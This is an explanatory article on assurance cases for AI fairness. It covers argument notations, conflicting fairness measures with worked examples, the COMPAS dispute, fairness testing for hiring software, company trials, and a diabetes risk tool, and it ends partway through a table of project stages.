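# Assurance cases for AI systems: arguing and evidencing claims of fairness and safety

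## What an assurance case is, and why fairness is hard to put into one

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. The property is most often safety, and the case is then called a safety case. The author starts from one broad claim, for instance that a reactor's shutdown system is acceptably safe, and divides it into narrower claims until each is narrow enough for a test result or a study to support it directly. A regulator or an outside critic can then object to a particular step in the argument. Since about 2020, researchers have applied the method to ethical properties of artificial intelligence (AI), fairness above all. Assurance cases are one form of assurance, a wider term for any activity that gives others justified confidence in a claim about a system, including audits and impact assessments.

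*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the method largely to British industry. British nuclear engineers have written safety cases for their designs since the late 1950s, following the 1957 accident at Windscale. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods to industry. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, although other things changed over the same period and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases. Early safety cases were prose narratives. Engineers who studied them in the 1990s had to annotate and cross-reference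 the text to find the argument, and practice moved towards setting out the argument step by step.

### A small case for a hospital triage tool

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) uses an imaginary hospital tool as its running example. A machine-learning model takes an arriving patient's symptoms and physiological measurements, estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate, and advises the clinician accordingly. A team that wants to show that such a tool is fair needs to start from a more specific claim than "this tool is fair", because any reader will ask which notion of fairness the team means. Burr and Leslie's better version names the technology, who uses it and in what setting, and the goal, which in their example is health equity.

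Adding some invented details turns the example into a small assurance case. The top claim, which the whole case has to establish, is that the tool catches deteriorating patients about equally often in every ethnic group when emergency staff at one hospital use it. The context specifies the hospital, the software version, the groups, and how close counts as "about equally" (say, within five percentage points).

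The team then needs a strategy, which is a stated principle for dividing the claim. Here it could divide the claim by whether unfairness might arise in the data, the model or the ward. That gives three supporting claims. The first is that the training data represent the patients the hospital sees, supported by a report from clinicians and social care workers who examined the dataset. The second is that the model's rate of missed cases differs little between groups, supported by a table of test results for each group. The third is that staff can question and overrule a score, supported by a study of nurses working with the tool.

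Evidence always needs a warrant, which is the reason for accepting that it supports a claim. A table of last year's test results supports a claim about next year's patients only if the two populations are alike and the hospital's records of who deteriorated are equally good for every group. The second condition is far from certain. Burr and Leslie describe diagnostic access bias, in which people with poor access to care are missing from medical data or receive different tests, so the data misstate how common a disease is among them. This doubt would remain even if the table contained no arithmetical errors. It is an example of a defeater, which is something that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

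Burr and Leslie judge evidence by three tests used in court. A fact must be relevant to the claim, material, meaning that it could change the decision, and admissible, which an anecdote would not be. How much evidence is needed also depends on the reader. Colleagues who trust the developers may accept a bare statement, while an external auditor would ask for the report behind it.

### Two notations and their source in Toulmin

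Engineers often draw a case as a diagram, and two notations are widely used. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the British firm Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines GSN's shapes and rules. It comes from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British association for safety-critical systems. The triage case is shown below in both notations.

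| Part of the triage case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim and supporting claims | "Goals", in rectangles | "Claims" |
| Strategy: go through data, model and ward | "Strategy", in a parallelogram; optional | "Argument", a node between a claim and its supporting claims |
| Evidence: test results for each group | "Solution", in a circle | "Evidence", in a rectangle |
| Context: hospital, software version, groups | "Context" box, on a hollow-headed arrow | Optional note with system information |
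| Reason why the division is sound | "Justification", in an oval marked J; optional | Justification in the argument node, with a "side-warrant" for the conditions |
| Direction of the arrows | From a claim down to its support | From the support up to the claim |

Rushby considers the differences in notation between GSN and CAE less important than the differences in how people use them. Authors using GSN may connect a claim directly to its supporting claims without stating a strategy, whereas CAE places more emphasis on explaining the step. If the strategy is missing, readers have to infer it and may reach different answers. This matters because a division into parts can look natural but fail to support the overall claim. In Rushby's example, an aircraft isn't safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Authors using CAE have to state the conditions under which the supporting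 claims establish the overall claim. Fairness arguments can fail in the same way. A tool can have equal error rates for men and women, and equal error rates across ethnic groups, but still perform worse for women of one ethnic group.

A tidy diagram does not guarantee a good argument in either notation. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that using GSN does not establish that an author's claims are true.

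Both notations draw on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s tried to describe how people argue outside formal logic. Burr and Leslie illustrate Toulmin's model with a knock at the door. The knock is the grounds, or evidence. The claim is that a friend has arrived, and "very likely" is its qualifier. The warrant, which connects the grounds to the claim, is that the friend was due at this hour. The example can be extended to cover the model's other two elements. A text message from the friend would be backing for the warrant, and a parcel delivery expected at the same time would be a rebuttal.

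Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence on assurance cases. In classical logic, one can check the reasoning without knowing anything about the subject, and Rushby would like every reasoning step in an engineering case to meet that standard, so that only the evidence is open to doubt. Toulmin gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter because the model was meant for disputes in which people do not share premises. Rushby grants that this has some appeal in ethics, where reasonable people may contest the whole basis of a debate. The objection is strong for safety engineering but much weaker when the top claim is about fairness, because people usually disagree about the premises of fairness claims.

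### From safety to ethical goals

By 2021 there was a small literature on assurance cases for machine learning, nearly all of it with safety as the top-level goal. Burr and Leslie discuss an argument pattern, a reusable template of claims, for showing that a model is interpretable enough for its context. Even there, the reason for interpretability was safe operation, with little attention to a patient's informed consent. Burr and Leslie also point out that a power station can run safely and reliably while polluting its surroundings.

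Burr and Leslie's proposal, ethical assurance, keeps the structure of a safety case and puts a goal such as fairness or explainability at the top. The team then has to decide what that goal means in its own project. Burr and Leslie want the people the system will affect to take part in that decision, and think a case made without them would lack moral legitimacy. They also make the notation simpler than GSN so that people without engineering training can follow a case and challenge it.

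A short example from Burr and Leslie shows what the change requires of an argument. A developer claims that a model produces fair outputs because its training included a fairness constraint, a mathematical condition that keeps some difference between groups small. As evidence, the developer offers the results of that training. Even if the results are excellent, the claim does not follow, because the developer has given no reason to think that this was the right constraint. Forcing the triage tool to flag equal shares of two groups, for instance, would be a strange way to make it fair if one group were much sicker than the other. Burr and Leslie supply the missing warrant, which is that the constraint is legitimate because a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it, after deliberation, as the most appropriate way to put the project's notion of fairness into practice.

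This warrant is about procedure, so critics can ask how the representatives were chosen and whether they understood the alternatives. Even a well-run consultation would not make up for a constraint that fails technically. Burr and Leslie accept that every such argument stays open to challenge, and they acknowledge the worry that a team may write its warrants afterwards to fit the evidence it happens to have. Still, critics who can read the warrant can see which reasoning to challenge, which they could not do from a table of results alone.

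The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York have since turned the idea into a method with an open-source tool, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA). Their *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* says the tool helps people develop and communicate arguments that a technology adheres to ethical principles. The Institute's training material calls a case with fairness as its goal a "fairness case", by analogy with a safety case. According to the Institute's documentation, reviewers can comment on individual elements of a case to question evidence or raise a concern.

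*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) names three basic elements of a TEA case: a goal claim, property claims about the project or system that together specify the goal, and evidence for those claims. In its toy example, the goal is that an AI system is explainable. One property claim is that trained professionals can explain how the system operates, supported by survey results from a user study. Another is that the model is inherently interpretable, supported by a description of the model. A first case is easy to draw with these three elements, but its argument can easily be left weak because they do not include the warrant, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a survey that only asked professionals whether they felt able to explain the system would not show that they can.

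### How 98% accuracy can hide unfairness

A medical model's overall accuracy is an obvious piece of evidence to offer, but it can hide the model's failures on a small group of patients. Burr and colleagues imagine an organisation that finds its diagnostic tool to be 98% accurate and concludes that it is safe to deploy. In their example of 100 patients, the tool is right about all 98 who belong to one group and wrong about both who belong to another.

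Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their size, so here it is 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%. A group that makes up 2% of the sample can therefore change overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, however badly the tool performs on it. Reporting accuracy for each group exposes the problem, but two patients are too few to establish the tool's true error rate in the second group. A tool with a true error rate of 30% in that group would get both patients wrong 9% of the time. To draw firm conclusions about small groups, the team has to plan from the start of the project to recruit more of their members into the test.

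### Three fairness measures that pull apart

Once the team has results for each group, it must decide which results should match. A fairness measure is a statistic that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups or between similar individuals. In the formulas below, P(x | y) means the probability of x among people for whom y is true.

Statistical parity asks that the tool flag the same share of each group:

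P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

Equal false-positive rates mean that patients who stay well face the same chance of a false alarm:

P(flagged | stays well, group A) = P(flagged | stays well, group B)

Equal predictive value means that a flag is right equally often:

P(deteriorates | flagged, group A) = P(deteriorates | flagged, group B)

Fairness measures differ in the evidence they need. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) explains that a team can use statistical parity without a record of the true outcomes, but needs that record for measures based on error rates.

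All three sound reasonable. To see whether one tool can meet them all, consider two groups of 100 patients. In group A 50 patients deteriorate and in group B 20 do, so the base rates (the shares who deteriorate) are 50% and 20%. Suppose that in both groups the tool catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate (the true-positive rate) and 80% of its flags are right (the predictive value).

| | Group A | Group B |
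|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags (80% of those patients) | 40 | 16 |
| All flags (80% of them correct) | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms | 10 | 4 |
| Patients who stay well | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A patient in group A who stays well is four times as likely to set off a false alarm as one in group B. Statistical parity fails as well, because the tool flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. Nobody has programmed any of this in. It follows from the base rates, by a formula that Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, made the centre of the debate. With p for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates:

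FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In a group of N people, p × N × TPR are correctly flagged. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of false flags, and dividing the false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who stay well gives the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV (below 100%) and the same TPR (above zero) but different p, their false-positive rates must differ.

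The team can equalize one measure across the groups only by making another unequal. If it raises group B's false-positive rate to 20%, to match group A's, and leaves the true-positive rates alone, group B has 16 false alarms and 16 correct flags, so only half of its flags are correct. If it instead lowers group A's false-positive rate to 5% and keeps the predictive value at 80%, the formula gives group A a true-positive rate of 20%, and the tool misses 40 of the 50 patients in that group who deteriorate. If it flags 50 patients in each group to achieve statistical parity, the predictive value in group B can be at most 40%, because only 20 patients there deteriorate.

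Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They ask for three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, so that, for example, three in ten of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The other two require balance between the groups. People who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. So if p is the share of the group with the outcome, x the average score of people without it, and y the average score of people with it, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). When x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless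 prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

### The COMPAS dispute

This arithmetic underlies the best-known dispute over algorithmic fairness. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score sold at the time by Northpointe, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with what 7,214 defendants did over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had been scored low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

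Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant much the same for either group. ProPublica's own tables support this, since 63% of the Black defendants with that label reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants. Overall, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. Chouldechova showed that when these overall rates differ this much, a score with about equal predictive value for both groups must have unequal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that each side was right by its own measure.

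The base rates explain only part of the gap. With ProPublica's counts in Chouldechova's formula, the ratio between the two false-positive rates, about 1.9, is the product of 1.6 from the base rates, 1.4 from a higher true-positive rate among Black defendants (72% against 52%) and 0.85 from the score's slightly higher predictive value for them. The gap also depends on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating.

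The evidence also has defects. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error had inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, whereas a corrected cut-off gives 36.2%. The error distorts the predictive values, including the figures of 63% and 59%, but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates on which ProPublica's charge rests. A more serious problem is that "reoffending" here means a new arrest. ProPublica cites researchers who suspected that bias in the justice system may distort measurements of true recidivism. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates partly reflect policing. Diagnostic access bias is the same kind of defeater for the triage tool's hospital records.

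### What a fairness claim can promise

Safety engineers can often start from a settled definition. Rushby notes that in American civil aviation, a failure that could prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. People argue much more about whether an aircraft meets this standard than about whether the standard defines safety correctly. Fairness has no such settled definition, and a team cannot solve this by testing for every measure it can think of. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. Approximate fairness remains possible, because a model can use features that carry only part of the information about group membership and keep some of its predictive power. But Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the closer a system comes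 to meeting all three of their fairness conditions, the closer the groups must be to having equal base rates, or the system to predicting perfectly.

So the top claim of a fairness case has to name a measure, the groups and a tolerable gap, and the case needs a warrant for each choice. Part of that warrant can come from how a flag affects people. Chouldechova considers a court that gives low-risk defendants a penalty t(L) and high-risk defendants a harsher penalty t(H). Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups is (t(H) − t(L)) times the difference in false-positive rates. If a false flag takes away someone's liberty, that is a strong reason to care about false positives. In the triage case, a flag brings a clinician to the bedside, and a missed patient is usually worse off than one who gets an unnecessary check. The team could use this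 to defend equal true-positive rates and accept false-positive rates of 20% and 5%, if the patients of group A, who would have most of the false alarms, had a say in the choice.

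## Hiring software: agreeing on tests for "fair enough"

A team that chooses its fairness measure, its groups and its tolerable gap after seeing a system's results can easily settle on numbers that the system already meets. Hauer, Adler and Zweig (2021), in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose that the team make these choices before it builds the system. Their running example is software that pre-selects job applicants. The people involved agree in advance on acceptance criteria, which are testable conditions, usually thresholds, that they will accept as sufficient. An assurance case then argues that a system meeting those criteria is fair enough to use.

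The proposal came from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI in the workplace. The project ran from March 2020 to November 2021 and covered industrial production, personnel management and recruiting, according to *ExamAI*, a summary by the German occupational safety body KAN.

Hauer and colleagues rely on tests because machine learning rules out the alternatives. In ordinary software, a programmer implements a written rule. With machine learning, developers can supply examples of fair decisions instead of writing a rule. But without a written rule, reviewers have nothing to prove the system correct against, and they can rarely work out what the trained model has learned. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, argue that discrimination often results from a failure to specify and verify fairness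 requirements, while earlier studies blamed flawed algorithms or biased data.

### From example situations to tests

The procedure for agreeing on tests comes from ordinary software development, where it is called acceptance test-driven development. Before anyone writes code, a customer, a developer and a tester meet to describe situations in which the software should behave in a certain way. They turn the situations into observable conditions and the conditions into tests, automated where possible. Hauer (2024) develops the proposal further in a doctoral thesis, *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, and explains that the tests should come first because developers who start with the code tend to write tests that match it, and to forget the same scenarios in both. Burr and Leslie had a similar worry about teams that write their warrants afterwards to fit the evidence.

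For a hiring tool, Hauer and colleagues want lawyers, data scientists, ethicists and members of groups that might suffer discrimination to join the usual participants, so that the situations come from as many perspectives as possible. The group writes each situation so that a newcomer can understand it quickly. One popular format is "given, when, then", as in "given two applications that differ only in gender, when the tool assesses them, then both get the same decision".

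Next, the group looks for a fairness measure that would detect each situation. Hauer and colleagues count about 20 such measures in the literature. They leave the choice of measures and thresholds to the group, so the examples and numbers below are invented.

| Situation the group wants to prevent | Measure that would detect it | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects qualified minority applicants more often than other qualified applicants | Difference in wrongful-rejection rates | At most 5 percentage points |
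| Women get fewer interviews than men with the same school grades | Difference in shortlisting rates within each grade band | At most 3 percentage points |
| The decision changes with the gender on the form | Share of decisions that change when testers swap the gender | At most 0.5% |
| The job advertisement puts older people off applying | None that uses only the applications received | None; the group documents the gap |

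The last row belongs in the record because Hauer and colleagues hold that the whole process around the software has to be fair, and testing the software alone cannot establish that.

It must also be possible to meet all the criteria at once. As the hospital example showed, some measures conflict whenever base rates differ, so a group that sets a strict limit for every measure may describe a tool that nobody can build. The group also needs a criterion for decision quality, because a tool that rejected every applicant would pass the first three rows of the table.

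Hauer concedes that stakeholders, who may lack technical training, can hardly be expected to name thresholds, and suggests that they work out concrete test cases with technical experts. An applicant may have no view on whether a gap of three percentage points is tolerable, but may well have one on a tool that turns away 8 of every 100 qualified women and 5 of every 100 qualified men. Alternatively, the developers can write the tests from looser descriptions and show them to the stakeholders afterwards, but any disagreement then delays the project. Hauer also suggests recording who is responsible if the system later fails a given requirement.

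All this takes several rounds of meetings. Hauer admits that it is hard to tell whether the benefits justify the effort, since no company will develop the same product twice, once with the method and once without it.

### Whose risk does "fair enough" limit?

The top claim in the hiring example is that the system is fair enough to minimize the risk of lawsuits. Hauer and colleagues take the idea from safety engineering, where the aim is protection from unreasonable risk. They consider a system free of discrimination impossible in principle, so a company can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company also can't take a threshold from the law, because legislators have given no clear, quantifiable model for measuring discrimination. If an applicant sues, the company can use the assurance case to explain its choices.

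This is probably not a fairness claim, because it concerns the company's own risk, whereas a safety case for an aircraft concerns the risk to the people on board. The expected number of lawsuits is roughly the number of applicants the tool treats unfairly, multiplied by the chance that such an applicant finds out and sues. With 200 unfair decisions and a 1% chance, the company can expect two lawsuits. It can halve that number by making half as many unfair decisions, or by making its rejection letters so vague that only half as many people suspect anything. Both changes would support the top claim equally well, but the second does nothing for the applicants. The claim also does not cover lawful unfairness.

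The proposal can meet this objection, because avoiding lawsuits is only one example of a goal that a company might set. The expert group looks for situations that people might perceive as unfair or discriminatory, and most of the resulting tests would be just as useful in a case about fairness. A better top claim would state what applicants can expect, for instance that qualified people from every group have about the same chance of an interview. Compliance with discrimination law could be a supporting claim. Fear of lawsuits would then be the company's motive for making the case, but not part of the argument.

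### Realistic and balanced samples

Even when everyone agrees on a measure and a limit, the result can depend on who is in the test data. Suppose that recruiters have marked 1,000 past applicants as qualified, and that the group will accept a tool that wrongly rejects at most 10% of them. In a realistic sample, 900 belong to the majority and 100 to a minority. In a balanced sample, there are 500 of each. Two imaginary tools get opposite results:

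| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections, majority | 5% | 12% |
| Wrongful rejections, minority | 30% | 4% |
| Realistic sample (900 and 100) | 45 + 30 = 75, or 7.5%: pass | 108 + 4 = 112, or 11.2%: fail |
| Balanced sample (500 and 500) | 25 + 150 = 175, or 17.5%: fail | 60 + 20 = 80, or 8%: pass |

The realistic sample shows how many errors the company will make but, like the diagnostic tool's 98% accuracy, it can hide a bad result for a small group. The balanced sample gives both groups equal weight, so it no longer matches reality. Hauer and colleagues therefore suggest that each sample might have its own threshold. With a limit of 10% on both, tools A and B each fail one of the two tests.

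Limiting both averages does not limit the gap between the groups. A tool that wrongly rejects nobody from the majority and 20% of the minority scores 2% on the realistic sample and 10% on the balanced one, and passes both. The gap itself needs a criterion, like the one in the first row of the earlier table. Hauer and colleagues also mention combining several measures in a weighted average, which has the same weakness because a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another.

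The gap does not depend on the mix of the sample, so for tool A it is 25 percentage points either way. A balanced sample still helps because it gives a more precise estimate for the minority. If the true rate of wrongful rejection is 30%, the usual 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points with 100 people and about four with 500. The 500 must be different people, because using the same 100 applications five times would balance the average without adding any information.

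The label "qualified" raises the same kind of doubt as the arrest records in the COMPAS data. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job, so the label depends on the recruiters' judgement. If recruiters underrate minority applicants, no choice of sample can correct for it.

School grades also complicate the comparison, because they may be related to both gender and ability to do the job. Suppose that 75% of the women and 50% of the men who apply have top grades. A tool that shortlists 60% of applicants with top grades and 20% of the rest, whatever their gender, will shortlist 50% of the women and 40% of the men. Another tool treats men the same way but shortlists only 50% of the women with top grades and 10% of the other women. It achieves statistical parity, because it shortlists 40% of each gender, but a woman's chance of being shortlisted is ten percentage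 points lower than that of a man with the same grades. Hauer and colleagues suggest that a group may want different thresholds for the whole dataset and for applicants with similar grades. If it does, the assurance case needs a warrant for treating grades as a legitimate basis for comparison.

### Swapping the gender on real applications

Hauer and colleagues also describe a counterfactual test. Testers take real applications, swap the recorded gender, run the tool again and compare the outcomes using various fairness measures. The test is practical for hiring because testers don't need to know which applicants were qualified. It would catch the tool in the last example if that tool used the gender field to mark women down.

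The choice of measure also matters here. If the swap turns 40 acceptances into rejections and 40 rejections into acceptances, the share of applicants on the shortlist stays the same. Comparing shares would therefore miss the 80 cases that gender decided, but counting the changed decisions would reveal them.

A tool that ignores the gender field will always pass the swap test, but it may still disadvantage women by marking down career breaks, part-time work or membership of a women's sports club. Testers could change those details too, but then they have to decide what else would be different about an applicant of another gender, and people will disagree about that. Passing the swap test is good evidence that the tool does not use the gender field unfairly, but weak evidence for the broader claim that women have a fair chance, so the case also needs the comparison within grade bands.

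### Supporting claims that can expire

In the assurance case, the test results support only some of the claims under "fair enough". Other claims describe how the group chose its measures, so that an auditor can check whether it followed its own procedure. Hauer and colleagues add claims that the conditions behind the tests still hold, such as that nobody has published a new fairness measure the group ought to consider, and that the known conflicts between measures haven't changed.

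These claims are true when the group writes them but may become false even if the software doesn't change. No automated test can check them, because someone has to search the literature and judge what is relevant. A careful case would therefore name the person responsible and the date of the last search.

The automated tests protect against other changes, because the company can repeat them whenever it retrains the model or edits the code. It can also monitor the tool in use. In one of Hauer's examples, the software computes a fairness measure for gender on each batch of decisions and records any result below 95%. A hiring tool can easily do this with shortlisting rates, which are available at once, but it can't compute wrongful-rejection rates until a recruiter has looked at the rejected applications.

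Hauer and colleagues accept that their procedure does not settle how to define fairness, and that two groups following it may arrive at different criteria. As of 2024, Hauer knew of no one who had tried the full combination of acceptance tests and an assurance case in practice.

### The Austrian trials

But researchers have tried assurance cases for fairness with real companies. The Austrian project fAIr by design ran from April 2021 to March 2024. Its record at the public funder FFG, *fAIr by design*, lists eight partners, including two universities and four small or medium-sized companies. *Integrating Fairness in AI Development* (Reisinger and Wazir, 2024) describes the project's work with three development teams.

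The best-documented trial concerned rotable, a start-up whose software schedules trainee doctors' hospital placements. Hauer facilitated, working with two people each from rotable, a technology consultancy and an innovation consultancy. The innovation consultants represented the people the schedules affect. Students, doctors and hospital administrators had been interviewed for the project beforehand, but none of them helped write the case. Burr and Leslie wanted the people a system affects to have a larger role than this.

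The interviews produced seven meanings of fairness. Trainees wanted the following:

- a real say in where they go
- a minimum period at each hospital
- similar total training times for everyone
- early notice of their placements
- no disadvantage because of gender, language or personal connections
- an understanding of how the plans come about
- access to statistics on whether the system meets these demands

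Only the fifth is about discrimination in the usual sense. A schedule that moved every trainee at a week's notice could pass any comparison between groups and still be unfair to all of them.

The team gave each meaning its own supporting claim and refined the case in meetings every three weeks. The resulting case had about 20 argument steps, 70 supporting claims and 80 places where the argument needed evidence. Many claims relied on the same evidence, so there were only about 30 different items. Half of the evidence was not yet available because the software lacked the necessary functions, such as a way for trainees to comment on their plan. About a quarter of the evidence concerned things nobody had originally planned, such as giving trainees statistics. The case was therefore more useful as a list of what to build than as proof that the software was fair. Rotable planned to revise the case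 every three months.

In the abstract of their lessons-learned paper at ICST (2023), a software testing conference, Hauer and three co-authors judged the method helpful to the company, especially for planning changes and preparing for regulation. But they had developed the process themselves and had no comparison with a team working without it. Confidentiality also prevented them from publishing the individual claims, so outsiders cannot check the argument for gaps.

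The trial also avoided the problem that had led Hauer, Adler and Zweig to rely on tests. Leiwand.ai, the Viennese firm where Reisinger and Wazir work, explains in *AI Tech & Solutions* that Rotable's algorithm was a mathematically defined formula. The consultants could inspect the code for sources of bias. The firm's other published example from the project is Intact, whose software detects anomalies in audits, including food safety audits. The testers built an open-source version of Intact's algorithm and ran it on data representative of the company's use. Their results support claims about Intact's own system only if the two versions behave alike.

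Reisinger and Wazir particularly stress the role of a "challenger", a person, technical or not, who joins the development process to point out anything unclear that could lead to unfairness. The challenger can ask what data a test needs, how the team will measure the result and what the team will do if the system fails. In assurance-case terms, the challenger looks for defeaters while the team can still act on them. The idea is sensible and fits Hauer's advice that the facilitator should not be one of the system's developers, who might steer the discussion away from known problems. But Reisinger and Wazir describe no particular flaw that a challenger found, so the trials provide little evidence of how well the role works.

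Reisinger and Wazir are more definite about the difficulties of fairness testing, which needs good data, experience with machine learning, and a willingness to spend time and money. Some companies struggled to learn about data quality, systematic evaluation and the testing of a model's components. These difficulties seriously limit the whole approach, since a threshold is of little use to a team that cannot measure whether its system meets it. Reisinger and Wazir recommend deciding at the start which tests are feasible, who will run them and what they require.

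All the teams came from small companies, start-ups, cultural organisations or non-profits. Reisinger and Wazir say they could not work with larger, more established organisations, which may manage their data better but face other problems. FFG's record lists one large enterprise among the partners without naming it, but presumably it did not supply a system for testing. Many large employers use hiring software, and the trials don't show whether a legal department would let a challenger see the data, or let an expert group write down situations in which the company's own software might discriminate.

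### E-LENS: starting from user requirements

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) describes a web platform from the University of Technology Sydney for assurance cases about AI ethics. Its case study also concerns hiring, with a system that shortlists job applicants, but this case starts with the users' ethical requirements, such as freedom from gender bias and transparent decisions. The supplier then provides evidence, and independent validators assess it.

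Zhou and Chen turn broad principles into testable requirements by adapting System Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method from safety engineering. Analysts name the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable, then the hazards that could lead to them, the actions that create the hazards and the possible causes of those actions. They use the causes to derive design constraints and then requirements, each of which has a method for checking it. In the worked example, on transparency, one bad action is giving a wrong explanation of a decision, and one possible cause is that the developers generated explanations from unsuitable data. A resulting requirement is that the data used to evaluate explanations resemble the system's real inputs.

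Zhou and Chen do not work through fairness in the same detail, but the chain might run as follows. The loss is that a qualified woman misses an interview because of her gender. The hazard is that the tool ranks applications with career breaks lower, and the cause is that it learned from past decisions by recruiters who did the same. The requirement would be a limit on how far a career break can lower an applicant's rank, which testers could check by adding breaks to real applications. Working from a harm to its possible causes is more systematic than collecting example situations, where an expert group might notice that few women are shortlisted but never think of career breaks.

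The two proposals also differ in when the process ends. Hauer and colleagues require the system to meet criteria that the group fixed in advance. In E-LENS, the supplier answers a checklist, partly in words and partly with computed measures of fairness and explainability. A validator marks each answer as satisfactory or sends it back with comments, and a regulator then checks for violations of the rules. The cycle continues until both are satisfied. Having an outside validator guards against suppliers approving their own work, but unless the validator sets a threshold beforehand, the supplier can keep negotiating over what counts as enough.

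Another weakness is that job applicants have no category of their own among Zhou and Chen's seven stakeholder groups. Zhou and Chen define AI users as people who rely on an AI system to inform their decisions, which in recruitment means the personnel department. Applicants belong at best to the general public, which Zhou and Chen leave out when they model what the stakeholders need from one another. A case built on recruiters' requirements could therefore overlook the people who have most reason to complain of unfairness. The case study also includes no thresholds or test results, so it does not show how large a gap between men and women the validators would have accepted.

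## Predicting high blood pressure in diabetes: fairness divided by project stage

The hiring proposals rely mostly on tests of software that is ready, or nearly ready, to use. By then a team has made many decisions that affect who benefits from the software, and it may only be able to reduce the effects of an earlier mistake. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides a fairness claim by project stage, from planning to withdrawal. The paper, from the University of York and the Alan Turing Institute, is separate from the Austrian project of the same name. It applies the TEA method to a tool that York researchers were developing for patients with type 2 diabetes.

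### The diabetes tool

Type 2 diabetes can lead to hypertension (high blood pressure), which makes heart attacks and strokes more likely. At a regular appointment, the tool would show the clinician whether a patient's risk of developing hypertension in the next six months is high or low, with an explanation. The clinician would consider this together with the patient's records and what the patient says.

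*Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data* (Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built the first version. The data came from Connected Bradford, a large database of health records from Bradford in northern England. According to Kaas and colleagues, the team started with 476,000 records of patients with type 2 diabetes and selected 42,000. Ozturk and colleagues write that the team selected 43,000 patients from 476,000 patients. The 476,000 figure probably counts records, because a later study of the same database used only 69,075 patients with type 2 diabetes.

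In *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) describe each row of the data as one visit, and note that some patients have many rows and newer patients only a few. This matters for fairness because, if the model learns from visits, people who see a doctor often have more influence on it.

The database has more than 14,000 variables, and the team kept the 20 that clinics recorded most often, such as body mass index (BMI) and blood cell counts. It trained four common types of machine-learning model (naive Bayes, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine) on 80% of the data. A further statistical model combined their predictions. The team tested all five on the remaining 20%, using accuracy and Cohen's kappa, a measure that adjusts for correct answers due to chance.

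### Twelve stages, each with a fairness question

Kaas and colleagues divide a project into design, development and deployment, with four stages in each. Their map of fairness considerations for these stages is a proof of concept, not a finished assurance case. The table lists their main concerns as questions, with the evidence that published work on the diabetes tool had provided by then.

| Stage | Fairness question | Evidence for the diabetes tool |
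|---|---|---|
| **Design** | | |
| Project planning | Did patients, clinicians and people from different backgrounds take part? | None |
| Problem formulation | Could the tool itself do harm, for instance by eroding clinicians' skills? | Possible harms named, but not studied |
| Data extraction or procurement | Are the records good enough, and are any groups missing? | Source and number of records, without a breakdown by group |
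| Data analysis | Has the team found and reduced biases in the data? | An analysis of what could go wrong with the training data |
| **Development** | | |
| Preprocessing and feature engineering | Did suitable people choose the variables and clean the data? | A clinician's advice on the variables |
| Model selection and training | Why these models, and how do they affect different groups? | Other diabetes researchers often use them |
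| Testing and validation | Why these measures? | They are the software's defaults |
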